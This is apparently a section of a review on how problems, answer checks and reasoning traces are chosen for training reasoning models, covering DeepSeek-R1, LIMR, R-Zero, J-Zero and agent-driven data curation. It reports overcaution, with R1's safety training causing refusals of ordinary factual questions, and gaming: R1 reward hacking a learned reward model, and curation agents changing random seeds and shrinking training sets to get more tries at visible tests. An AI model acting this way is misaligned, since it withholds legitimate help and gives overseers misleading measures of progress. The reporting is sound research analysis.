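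DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for this rather than relying on demonstrations. R1's last stage of reinforcement learning included 12,000 safety questions, and a separate model trained on ranked responses rewarded harmless behaviour. That model scored the whole response, including the trace, while the reward for helpfulness was based only on the final summary.

Even so, R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base. DeepSeek tested both on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Without the external filter DeepSeek uses on its own service, 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. The gap was widest for questions about harming people, at 32.5% for R1 and 17.5% for V3, while the rates for discrimination were about the same. With the filter, the overall rates fell to 8.5% for R1 and 5.3% for V3.

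On HarmBench, a public safety test, R1 scored 35.0% without the filter and V3 scored 67.0%. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score mainly to copyright, since the model would write out song lyrics on request. Hiding the reasoning trace from the judge raised R1's score to 58.0%, which means much of the objectionable material was in the trace rather than the answer.

The safety reward also made R1 decline to answer some ordinary questions. On a Chinese test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%, because of these refusals. DeepSeek's team reports that R1 could score above 70% without this safety training.

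## Choosing problems and checks for reinforcement learning

R1-Zero learned long reasoning without demonstrations, but people still had to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. Defenders of human selection can therefore also argue that when a model writes its own traces, human selection still matters in choosing the problems it practises on and the checks that decide its reward.

### When 16 attempts teach nothing

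The choice of problem matters because R1-Zero's training depended on each attempt's advantage, the value A that compares its reward with the rest of the group. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. If correct attempts earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and a share p of the group is correct, then

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
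|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A model can waste attempts even on problems it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. If it solves the problem half the time, a group of 16 attempts is almost never wasted. The useful range of difficulty also shifts as the model improves, so a selection made before training gradually goes out of date.

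### DeepSeek's problems and how it checked them

*DeepSeek-R1* lists the problems by type.

| Type | Number | Content | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition questions | Match with a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Programming contests and bugs from GitHub | Tests that run the program |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half on chemistry | Match with the correct option |
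| Logic | 15,000 | Brain-teasers from the web and generated puzzles | Automatic check of the answer |
| General | 66,000 | Writing, editing, factual questions, role-play | A model that scores responses |

(The paper's text counts 8,000 bug-fixing problems in addition to the 17,000 contest problems, while its table gives 17,000 for both.)

DeepSeek chose problems whose answers could be checked automatically. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify, so the mathematics problems all end in a number, an expression or an equation. The science questions are all multiple choice, with four to eight options. A model trained this way gets no direct practice at tasks that can't be checked automatically, even valuable ones.

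Code problems needed more preparation. The team collected 7,655 of them from Codeforces and AtCoder, two contest sites that do not publish their tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test cases. The team discarded any test that correct submissions failed, then chose from the rest those that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. The paper describes this process under its cold-start data. It doesn't specify who wrote the submissions, but those on contest sites come mostly from human competitors, so the team relied on past human work to select the model's tests.

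### What 5.3 million attempts cost

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million in total. Some attempts were tens of thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek estimates that the training cost $202,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That is almost 4 cents an attempt, or 61 cents for a group of 16.

These figures support careful selection. If a fifth of the groups had been all right or all wrong, about $40,000 would have bought nothing. Spread over the 80,000 reasoning problems in the table, the run cost about $2.50 a problem, enough to pay someone to look at each one briefly. (The paper also says that training made 1.6 passes over the data, which implies about 208,000 problems. If R1-Zero's set was that large, the figure is closer to $1.)

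A program can usually find useless problems more efficiently than a person can. It can drop any problem that the model solves on every attempt or on none. But if the model never solves a problem, its attempts don't show whether the problem is too hard for now or has a wrong answer key. Telling the two apart takes a stronger model, as in LIMO's filter, or a person who can solve the problem.

### Choosing 1,389 problems out of 8,523

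Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, tested selection for reinforcement learning directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 problems from the harder levels of MATH and recorded its average reward on each problem after every pass. They then scored each problem i by how closely its rewards followed the average for the whole set:

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - r_{\text{avg}}^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - r_{\text{avg}}^k)^2}$$

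Here r is the reward on pass k. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. Suppose the average reward across problems is 0.1 on the first pass, 0.4 on the second and 0.7 on the third. A problem with rewards of 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.98. One that the model always solves scores 0, and one that it always gets wrong scores −1.07. The team kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6, which excluded problems the model always solved or always got wrong.

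| Training | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 40.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, full set | 8,523 | 32.5 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, random | 1,389 | 25.8 | 66.0 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, chosen | 1,389 | 32.5 | 78.0 | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuning on s1's data | 1,000 | 15.8 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
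| Fine-tuning on LIMO's data | 817 | 15.8 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 45.7 |

(AMC 2023 is a US competition with 40 problems in this version.)

The chosen set matched the full set and beat the random control by 8.7 points on average. On MATH500, the gap was 12 points, more than four times the standard error from the choice of test questions. The effect is much larger than in most of the fine-tuning comparisons, although the paper reports only one score for each set.

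No person picked the problems. The method doesn't save computing time at first, because a developer has to train on all 8,523 problems to find the 1,389 it selects. It would save time later if the same 1,389 problems worked for training other models, but the paper doesn't test this.

*LIMR* also concludes that small models learn more from reinforcement learning than from a few demonstrations. The comparison probably put the demonstrations at a disadvantage, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B can handle only 4,096 tokens and every reasoning trace that s1 took from MATH was longer than 5,600 tokens. A later small model, OpenThinker3-7B, did learn from traces, but it was trained on 1.2 million of them.

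### One problem, a thousand attempts at a time

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (April 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues reduced the training set to a single problem. They ranked 1,209 mathematics problems by how much Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's success rate on each had varied during an earlier training run, then trained fresh copies of the model on one problem each. Every batch repeated that problem 128 times, and the model made eight attempts at each repetition, or 1,024 attempts per training step.

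The top-ranked problem is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. Its answer key is slightly off, listing 12.8 when the exact answer rounds to 12.7. The problem isn't hard, and the untrained model already gave 12.7 in more than half its attempts.

| Training problem | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| All 1,209 | 75.2 |
| Ranked 1st | 74.0 |
| Ranked 7th | 64.0 |
| Ranked 13th | 74.4 |
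| Ranked 1,207th (wrong answer key) | 54.0 |
| Ranked 1,208th (too hard) | 45.0 |
| Ranked 1,209th | 72.2 |

Training on one problem produced test scores within about a point of those from training on all 1,209. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising long afterwards. By step 1,860, its reasoning on the training problem was a jumble of several languages, but its answers to test problems were still readable and accurate.

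The other rows are evidence against reading this as an extreme success for selection. Of the 14 problems the team tried one at a time, 12 gave scores between 64.0% and 74.4%. The lowest-ranked problem did better than most of those near the top. On the two that failed, the model almost never earned a reward.

Much of the gain came from formatting rather than mathematics. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for giving an answer in a readable format, whether or not it was right, its MATH500 score rose by about 29 points. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem added another 7.4 points. The reported scores are also slightly inflated, because the team saved the model every 20 steps and picked the version that did best on the tests.

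The team also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on either the 16 top-ranked problems or 16 drawn at random. It averaged 42.5% over six tests with the top-ranked problems, 40.2% with the random ones and 42.8% with all 1,209 problems. The 2.3-point gain over random selection is in line with what selection usually achieves in fine-tuning.

The result also raises a question about LIMR's random control. Training on 16 random problems brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 76.0% on MATH500, while training the same starting model on LIMR's 1,389 random problems brought it to only 66.0%. The pools, algorithms and ways of choosing a checkpoint differ, but these differences don't obviously explain why training on so many more problems gave a much lower score. LIMR's random run may have gone badly, in which case the 12-point gap between its selected and random problems overstates the benefit of selection.

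More problems helped a model that could already reason at length. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.4% before this training, 44.3% after training on one problem, 47.9% with 16 and 49.1% with all 1,209. Training on one problem seems to be enough to correct a model's output format and bring out habits it already has, but seems to help less when the model already uses those habits.

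Alibaba's Qwen3 team used only about 4,000 problems for the reinforcement learning that followed the cold start, and this added 15 points to the largest model's AIME 2024 score. Even a large model can evidently improve a lot without the tens of thousands of problems DeepSeek used. But without a comparison run on 4,000 random problems, we can't tell how much the choice of problems contributed.

The best single problem for training may be an artificial one rather than one a person would write. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a problem engineered to combine several sciences and a wide range of skills trained a model better than any natural problem it was compared with, and better than larger datasets.

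### Problems that models set themselves

If nearly any problem of suitable difficulty works for training, a model could write its own. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both propose and solve programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever one is missing.

The cookie problem illustrates all three types. A program for it multiplies the number of batches by 24 and divides by the number of people. The model might be given the program and the input (4, 16) and have to predict the output, 6. It might be given the program and the output 6 and have to find an input that produces it, such as (4, 16) or (2, 8). Or it might be given several inputs with their outputs and have to write the program. In every case, a computer can check the answer by running the code, so nobody has to write an answer key.

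The model earns a reward for proposing a task as well as for solving one:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the success rate is 0 or 1} \\ 1 - \text{success rate} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore scores 0.75. This rule sets the difficulty automatically and adjusts it as the model improves, which a fixed list of problems cannot do.

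Zhao and colleagues compared their models with others trained by reinforcement learning on problems that people had chosen. The table shows average scores on three coding tests and six mathematics tests.

| Model | Starting model | Human-chosen problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
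| PRIME-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The paper's main claim is that its best model beat the best rival by 1.8 points overall (50.4% against 48.6%). But those two models had different starting points, and when the starting model was the same, Open-Reasoner-Zero beat the paper's model by 1.8 points. Training on human-chosen mathematics problems also led to higher mathematics scores, by up to 6.7 points. The self-taught models still came close, gaining 10.9 and 15.2 points on the mathematics tests without any mathematics problems in this training.

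The gains depended on the starting model, as they do with demonstrations. Larger Qwen coding models gained more, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when trained on human-chosen problems. The Llama version also occasionally wrote reasoning that worried the team enough to call for safety training.

### Labels by majority vote

Absolute Zero checks answers reliably by running code, but this limits it to tasks that code can express. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by having the model produce its own answer key. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions. Another, the Solver, answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the key. The Challenger's reward is highest when half the answers match the key. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers matched.

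This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.9%. Questions from an untrained Challenger raised it to 45.0%, so training the Challenger to write questions of the right difficulty accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that training accounted for only about a third of the gain.

The majority answer can be wrong. If most attempts at the cookie problem leave out the conversion from dozens to cookies, half a cookie becomes the answer in the key, and training rewards the mistake. The one-example experiments suggest that this is worse than having no usable key. Wang, Yang and colleagues changed the answer to the sail problem to 4, which the model could learn to give, and the model's best MATH500 score was 57.0%. The score was 64.4% when they used 929,725, which the model never gave.

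R-Zero's answer keys got worse as its questions got harder. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the keys' accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model. The models' scores eventually fell too. The smallest model Huang and colleagues tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

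Wrong answer keys may not be the only cause of the decline. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes it partly to questions that look new but exercise the same skills as earlier ones. R-Zero penalizes similar wording, but only within one batch, so the Challenger could repeat questions from earlier batches or reuse a problem with different names and objects.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much new material each round contained. They fitted a small language model to one round's questions and answers, then tested how much worse it predicted the next round's. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, this difference reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. They propose stopping when the difference stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. This rule avoids the decline, but the model still stops improving.

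Some researchers bring in outside material instead. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human-written problems as examples and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions they write themselves, but lets them use an external search engine.

### Who checks the checker?

The most successful of these systems so far improves the check along with the problems. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) added a third model, the Judge, which scores the Solver's answers. After each round, they trained the Judge on pairs of answers in which one ought to be better than the other. In some pairs, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well. In others, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task should be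 better than one written in a single attempt.

J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds, while R-Zero and a related system peaked in round 2. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, J-Zero raised the average score across mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following from 44.9% to 54.4%, compared with 49.6% for R-Zero. With a fixed Judge, J-Zero stopped improving earlier and ended at 52.7%.

The assumption about pairs didn't always hold. The team had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, and the assembled ones won only 21% of comparisons in the first round. They began to win more than half in round 4, once the Solver could handle the smaller tasks.

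J-Zero also relies on some human data, despite its name. The Judge began as an existing reward model, a model trained on preferences between answers, and both people and AI had curated those preferences. The largest Solver, with 8 billion parameters, scored only 19.6% on AIME 2024. Chu and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained on human-chosen problems, so the results don't show that self-written problems are an adequate replacement.

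A model trained against a learned reward model can earn higher rewards without getting better at the work, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this with R1. For general requests, which have no answer key, the team trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses ranked by DeepSeek-V3. When R1 trained against it for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this risk as the reason for not using learned reward models on reasoning problems. The team used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

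Automated methods are good at finding problems of the right difficulty because a model's success rate is easy to measure. They are less reliable at defining a good answer when no program can verify one. A laboratory with a limited budget for experts would probably do better to have them write and audit the checks for such answers than rank problems by hand.

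## The case that machines can do the selecting

In LIMR, a program picked the problems for reinforcement learning without human review. Some researchers argue that demonstrations for fine-tuning can be chosen the same way, so people don't have to do the selecting even where it helps. Much of the argument is about time. A trace of 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words, or half an hour of reading, so a person would need about 500 hours to read a thousand of them. A program can score every trace in a pool of 100,000, and it can use information that no reader has, such as the probability the student model already assigns to each token.

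Supporters of this view only need to show that models trained on machine-selected examples are as good as those trained on expert-selected ones, not that programs judge reasoning better than experts do.

### 170 unvetted traces against 123 vetted ones

One of the few direct comparisons is in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022). The researchers had a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 write short traces for multiple-choice questions about dates. A program kept the 170 traces that ended in the right answer. The researchers then read these and found that 47, or 28%, contained wrong or misleading steps. They fine-tuned smaller GPT-3 models on all 170 traces and, separately, on the 123 left after removing the flawed ones.

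| Training set | Traces | 1.3 billion parameters (%) | 6.7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, checked by program | 170 | 38.7 | 60.4 |
| Right answer and sound reasoning, checked by people | 123 | 28.8 | 55.0 |
| Right answer, cut at random to the same size | 123 | 18.9 | 50.5 |

The unvetted set did better only because it had 47 more examples. At equal size, students trained on the human-vetted traces, which had fewer errors, scored higher, by 9.9 points for the smaller student and 4.5 for the larger. The test had only 111 questions, so the gaps for the larger student amount to five or six questions each.

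Whether vetting is worthwhile therefore depends on how easily a developer can get more traces. When Ho and colleagues had the teacher generate eight traces per question instead of one, without human vetting, the larger student's score rose from 60.4% to 83.8%, above the teacher's 73.9%. The situation of a developer with a fixed pool, or with only enough computing time for a small set, is closer to the equal-size comparison, where human checking helped.

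The researchers checked whether the reasoning was correct. Most newer automatic methods try to measure how much a particular student model will learn from a trace, which is harder for a person to judge.

### Unfamiliar, but not too unfamiliar

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five student models on traces from each of 11 teachers. The teachers' own test scores correlated only weakly with how well their students did (0.23 on average). The team wanted a better predictor that a program could calculate before training.

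Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, combines two numbers for each token in a trace. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives the token, so it is high for unexpected tokens. Rank is the token's position in the student's list of candidates, where 1 is the most probable. The score for a trace x is

$$\text{RSR}(x) = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}(t_k),\, 100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}(t_k)}$$

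and lower is better. Suppose the student is halfway through a trace for the cookie problem. If the next token has a probability of 90% and ranks first, its surprisal is about 0.105 and its ratio is 9.5. The student would have written it anyway. If the token has a probability of 0.01% and ranks 60th, its surprisal is 9.2 and its ratio is 6.5. But a token with a probability of 5% that ranks third has a surprisal of 3.0 and a ratio of only 1.0. (The probabilities and ranks are invented.) The measure favours traces that the student wouldn't have produced itself but that fit its habits well enough to learn from.

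To test it, the team gathered 33 traces for each of 5,000 mathematics problems, three from each teacher, and used different methods to pick one trace per problem. The table gives each student's average score on four mathematics tests. For comparison, the last row shows the result of using all the traces from the single teacher that suited each student best.

| How the trace was picked | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
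|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Longest | 71.4 | 27.3 | 45.4 | 51.3 | 27.1 |
| Score based on word frequencies | 72.3 | 25.8 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Highest rating from a judge model | 73.4 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Lowest surprisal | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |
| Best single teacher | 77.4 | 28.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 34.2 |

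The ratio beat random picking by 6.4 to 8.4 points, far more than the usual margin over random controls of zero to two points. The last row explains most of the difference. A random pick draws equally on all 11 teachers, including some that suited the students badly. For example, training on traces from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus alone left Qwen3-14B at 54.1. The ratio added at most 1.2 points over using the best teacher alone, and did slightly worse for one student.

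So the method works mainly as a way of choosing teachers. That is still valuable because the ratio needs about 200 traces from each teacher and no training, whereas the team had to train every student on every teacher's traces to identify the best teacher. In a separate test with six teachers, the ratio ranked the best one first for three of the five students and the second-best one first for the other two. This result suggests that a program could also do much of the work of choosing the teacher, which defenders of human curation can cite as a human contribution.

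### Judging a trace by its opening

Other methods estimate how training on an example would change the student. Calculating this for full traces takes a lot of compute, but *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* shows that the first 1,000 tokens may be enough. Its method, TEMP, first adds random noise to the student's parameters until the loss (total surprisal) on the opening tokens is two to three times higher. It then measures the loss on the first 100 tokens of each trace, where a model usually restates the problem. Noise impairs the student more on hard problems than on easy ones, so a high loss suggests a hard problem. TEMP divides the traces from each source into two groups and drops the easier one.

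Next, the program selects for variety. It takes the direction in which fine-tuning moves the student's parameters, creates several versions of the student further along that direction, and records each version's loss on the first 1,000 tokens of each trace. Traces with similar patterns of loss should change the student in similar ways, and the paper proves a limit on how much their effects can differ along that direction. The program therefore groups traces by pattern and takes the four from each group whose loss rises most.

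The researchers used TEMP to choose 1,000 examples from a pool of 23,493 medical questions. On average across ten medical tests, TEMP beat the next-best method by up to 1.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 points with Llama-3.1-8B. Language models had helped filter one of the competing sets for difficulty and variety. On a mathematics pool, TEMP processed 91% fewer tokens than methods that scored whole traces.

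That saving leaves out a large amount of computation, because finding the direction of fine-tuning requires fine-tuning a model first. The researchers used a model trained on the entire medical pool, and a version trained for much less time gave worse results. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) raises this objection and proposes predicting the quality of a trace before the teacher has finished writing it.

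### Matching examples to a target

In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of what to train on when the developer knows what the model is for. The developer supplies 50 problems of the target kind, each with a checked R1 trace. A program selects the problems in the pool that are closest in meaning to these, keeping three times as many as it needs. For each one, it calculates the gradient (the direction in which training on the example would change the student's weights) and compares it with the gradients of the 50 reference problems.

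A direct comparison doesn't work well, because long traces mostly push a model in the same few directions. In the mathematics pools that the team examined, 50 directions accounted for almost 90% of the variation, so the rankings came out much the same whatever the target was. The program therefore subtracts the average gradient and removes the main shared directions. It then scores each candidate i as

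$$s_i = d_i\, m_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j \in N_q(i)} \cos(\tilde{g}_i, \tilde{g}_j)$$

g̃ is a gradient after this cleaning, and d is the average similarity between the candidate's gradient and the q reference gradients closest to it. The factor m is the size of the part of the candidate's gradient that lies along the directions of the reference gradients. A high score means the example would push the student strongly in the desired direction.

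The team selected 10,000 examples from 93,000 mathematics traces and trained a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them.

| Selection | Examples | Tokens per pass (millions) | Average of eight tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 60 | 55.0 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 10,000 | 35 | 51.2 |
| TEMP | 10,000 | 65 | 57.5 |
| Longest traces | 10,000 | 142 | 58.7 |
| DeGMatch | 10,000 | 87 | 60.7 |
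| Whole pool | 93,000 | 561 | 58.8 |

DeGMatch beat the random set by 5.7 points and the longest traces by 2.0, while using 39% fewer tokens than the longest traces. Part of the gain comes from specialization, because DeGMatch used a separate training set and model for each of the eight tests, while the random and longest-trace sets were each used for all eight. The whole-pool score comes from a model released by another project, so that comparison is less controlled.

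The simplest rule in the table, taking the longest traces, beat both TEMP and the rank-surprisal ratio. But on the programming test LiveCodeBench, the student scored only 16.3% after training on the 3,000 longest code traces, compared with 19.4% for a random set and 21.4% for DeGMatch.

Selection by the rank-surprisal ratio scored almost four points below random selection. Yang and colleagues had mainly tested the ratio for choosing between several traces for the same problem. When Lee and colleagues used it to choose between problems, it picked much shorter traces than a random draw did. Automatic selection can therefore do harm when a developer applies a good rule to the wrong task, and a person still has to notice the mismatch or run the experiment that reveals it.

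### A direct test against s1K

*AIR* compares automatic selection with s1's chosen thousand, using the same pool of 59,000 questions. Its score relies on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on as it writes. Some heads mainly copy information from earlier in the text, as a model has to do when it reuses the 96 cookies from a previous step. The program finds the 5% of heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that copy most reliably and disables them by making them spread their attention evenly. It then measures how much worse the weakened model predicts each trace:

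$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_t \left[\ell_{\text{weak}}(x_t) - \ell_{\text{full}}(x_t)\right]}{\sum_t \ell_{\text{full}}(x_t)}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on each token. A trace with a total loss of 20 under the full model and 26 under the weakened one scores 0.3. The program keeps the traces with the highest scores, on the assumption that their steps depend heavily on one another.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a thousand examples chosen this way, first with Gemini's traces and then with R1's for the same questions.

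| Teacher | Selection | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Random | 30.0 | 20.0 | 90.4 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Gemini | s1K | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 | 56.5 |
| Gemini | AIR | 50.0 | 23.3 | 90.8 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| R1 | Random | 50.0 | 36.7 | 94.8 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| R1 | s1K | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 | 65.4 |
| R1 | AIR | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 66.7 | 67.1 |

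The two selections performed about equally well. With Gemini's traces, s1K was slightly ahead on three tests and tied on the fourth. With R1's traces, the automatic set's overall lead came almost entirely from 12 more correct answers on GPQA Diamond. The paper describes its method as better on all four tests with R1's traces, but the two sets' AIME scores are identical.

This supports the view that a program can replace the s1 team's rules, but it isn't quite a comparison of human and machine selection. The paper calls s1K manually curated, although a program selected most of its examples. The automatic method also copied s1K's proportions of mathematics, science and other subjects, so it relied on one of the s1 team's decisions.

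The same score can pick out individual steps. When the researchers gave double weight in training to the highest-scoring 20% of steps in each s1K trace by R1, the average rose from 65.4% to 70.3%. Giving extra weight to random steps made almost no difference. A thousand traces contain around 265,000 steps, too many for a team to select from by hand. The researchers chose the weight and percentage after comparing several on three of the four tests, so the reported gain is probably too high.

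### Agents that choose, train and try again

In all these methods, a researcher first decides what to measure. A more ambitious approach gives that decision to a coding agent, a language model that can write programs, run them and read the results. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a pool of 665,000 training examples, most of them pairing images with text, and asked them to choose 10,000. An agent wrote a selection program and submitted the resulting set. A fixed procedure trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, on that set and returned its scores on eight tests. The agent then revised its program and tried again, for ten rounds.

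| Selection | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 28.8 |
| Random, average of ten draws | 10,000 | 31.9 |
| Random, best of ten draws | 10,000 | 32.5 |
| ARDS (published algorithm) | 10,000 | 33.2 |
| ICONS (published algorithm) | 10,000 | 33.3 |
| LESS (published algorithm) | 10,000 | 33.6 |
| Claude Code, no guidance | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| Claude Code, required to adapt published methods | 10,000 | 34.0 |
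| The same, best session | 10,000 | 34.9 |
| ICONS | 100,000 | 34.5 |
| Whole pool | 665,000 | 37.1 |

Without guidance, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, matched the best published algorithm. OpenAI's Codex scored 33.3, and agents running two open models scored 32.8 and 33.2. In a second task, filtering image-caption pairs for pretraining, Claude Code's selection averaged 0.166, compared with 0.147 for the best published filter and 0.134 for the unfiltered pool.

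The agents ran experiments reliably but planned them conservatively. In one typical session, Claude Code began by balancing the sources and spent most of the remaining rounds adjusting their proportions. Across sessions, only 27% of its attempts used a new kind of method. Giving it a list of possible strategies raised that share to 43% but did not improve its best score, because it tended to mention a sophisticated idea in its notes and then implement a simple version.

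A stricter instruction worked better. When each round required naming a published method, explaining why it applied and turning it into code, 67% of attempts involved something new. The best session produced a rule that kept examples with a high loss but removed those with the very highest, which were probably noise. It scored 34.9, more than ICONS did with ten times as many examples. But results varied widely, and another session with the same instructions scored only 32.6. A different strict instruction, to justify each change with evidence from earlier rounds, lowered the average to 32.9, so people had to work out which kind of guidance helped.

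In *AutoSFT*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw the same narrowness in a different task when they asked a single Codex agent to choose data for teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base to follow instructions. The agent submitted 33 rounds and in every one adjusted how much data to take from each category. Its best result came in round 9.

The researchers attribute this partly to overload. Training logs and other output kept filling the agent's working memory, and it had to summarize and discard its history ten times. The researchers gave the routine work to a second agent and had four more examine the training data, the student's mistakes, the learning curves and the earlier rounds. When each setup ran for 30 rounds, adding the four analysts raised the best IFEval score from 60.6% to 67.1%. More than half of the changes now repaired examples or replaced their answers, which the single agent had never tried.

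### Better selection or more attempts at the test

In both studies, the agents could see their scores on the tests later used to judge them, and only the best round counted, so an agent could improve its result by luck. Kang and colleagues found that unguided agents sometimes just changed the random seed. In one session, taking 2,500 examples from one source and 1,875 from each of the others scored 33.6, while taking 3,000 and 1,750 scored 33.0. The difference in score between such similar recipes is probably mostly chance.

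The best of ten random draws is a fairer baseline than the average, because Claude Code also had ten attempts. Claude Code still beat that baseline by 1.2 points, so luck alone doesn't explain the result. The published algorithms nearly tied with Claude Code without repeated attempts, which makes their result more impressive than it looks.

Agents may also train on fewer examples to fit in more attempts. In a study by He and colleagues, an agent with a ten-hour limit trained on up to 264,000 examples in the early rounds but only 69,000 by the end. Smaller sets made each round faster, leaving time for more rounds. The sets didn't shrink this way when a target score replaced the time limit.

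Contamination is a separate risk, because an agent could raise its score by training on the test questions. Kang and colleagues checked every submission for exact matches and long overlaps with the tests before allowing any training. He and colleagues similarly checked the examples that their agents wrote. These checks catch copied questions, but they don't stop an agent from gradually fitting its selection to a test it sees after every round.

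*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by keeping the final questions hidden. Its agents had five rounds to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code at once. They searched Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, and could train on up to 40,000 examples per round. After each round they saw results on one set of questions, and the researchers later scored the models on another.

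The gains on the hidden questions were modest. Averaged over three base models and five subjects, the version that had looked best during the run gained 2.3 points with Claude Code and 0.6 with Codex, and lost 0.3 with CheetahClaw, an agent running a DeepSeek model. The largest gain was in medicine, where Claude Code raised Ministral-3-3B from 23.7% to 38.5%. That base model often failed to end its answers with an option letter, so part of the improvement came from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format.

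Mathematics scores mostly fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 65.3% before training, 61.0% after Claude Code's best round and 56.7% after CheetahClaw's. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the best round came before the last one, so continuing often undid earlier progress.

Two runs by the same agent also shared more of their datasets than two runs by different agents, and the overlap was no greater when both runs were training the same base model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents were not adapting their choices to the model being trained. That is a serious weakness if the best training set depends on the model, as the experiments with different student models suggest.

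The hidden questions are a good but imperfect safeguard. For every subject except code, they came from the same test collections as the visible questions, so the agents were already familiar with that kind of question.

### Compared with whom?

None of these agent experiments compared the agent with a person choosing from the same pool. In Kang's study, "human-designed" means an algorithm that researchers published. Beating that algorithm shows that an agent can save a research team some work, but not that it selects better than an expert who can inspect the data and run ten experiments of their own.

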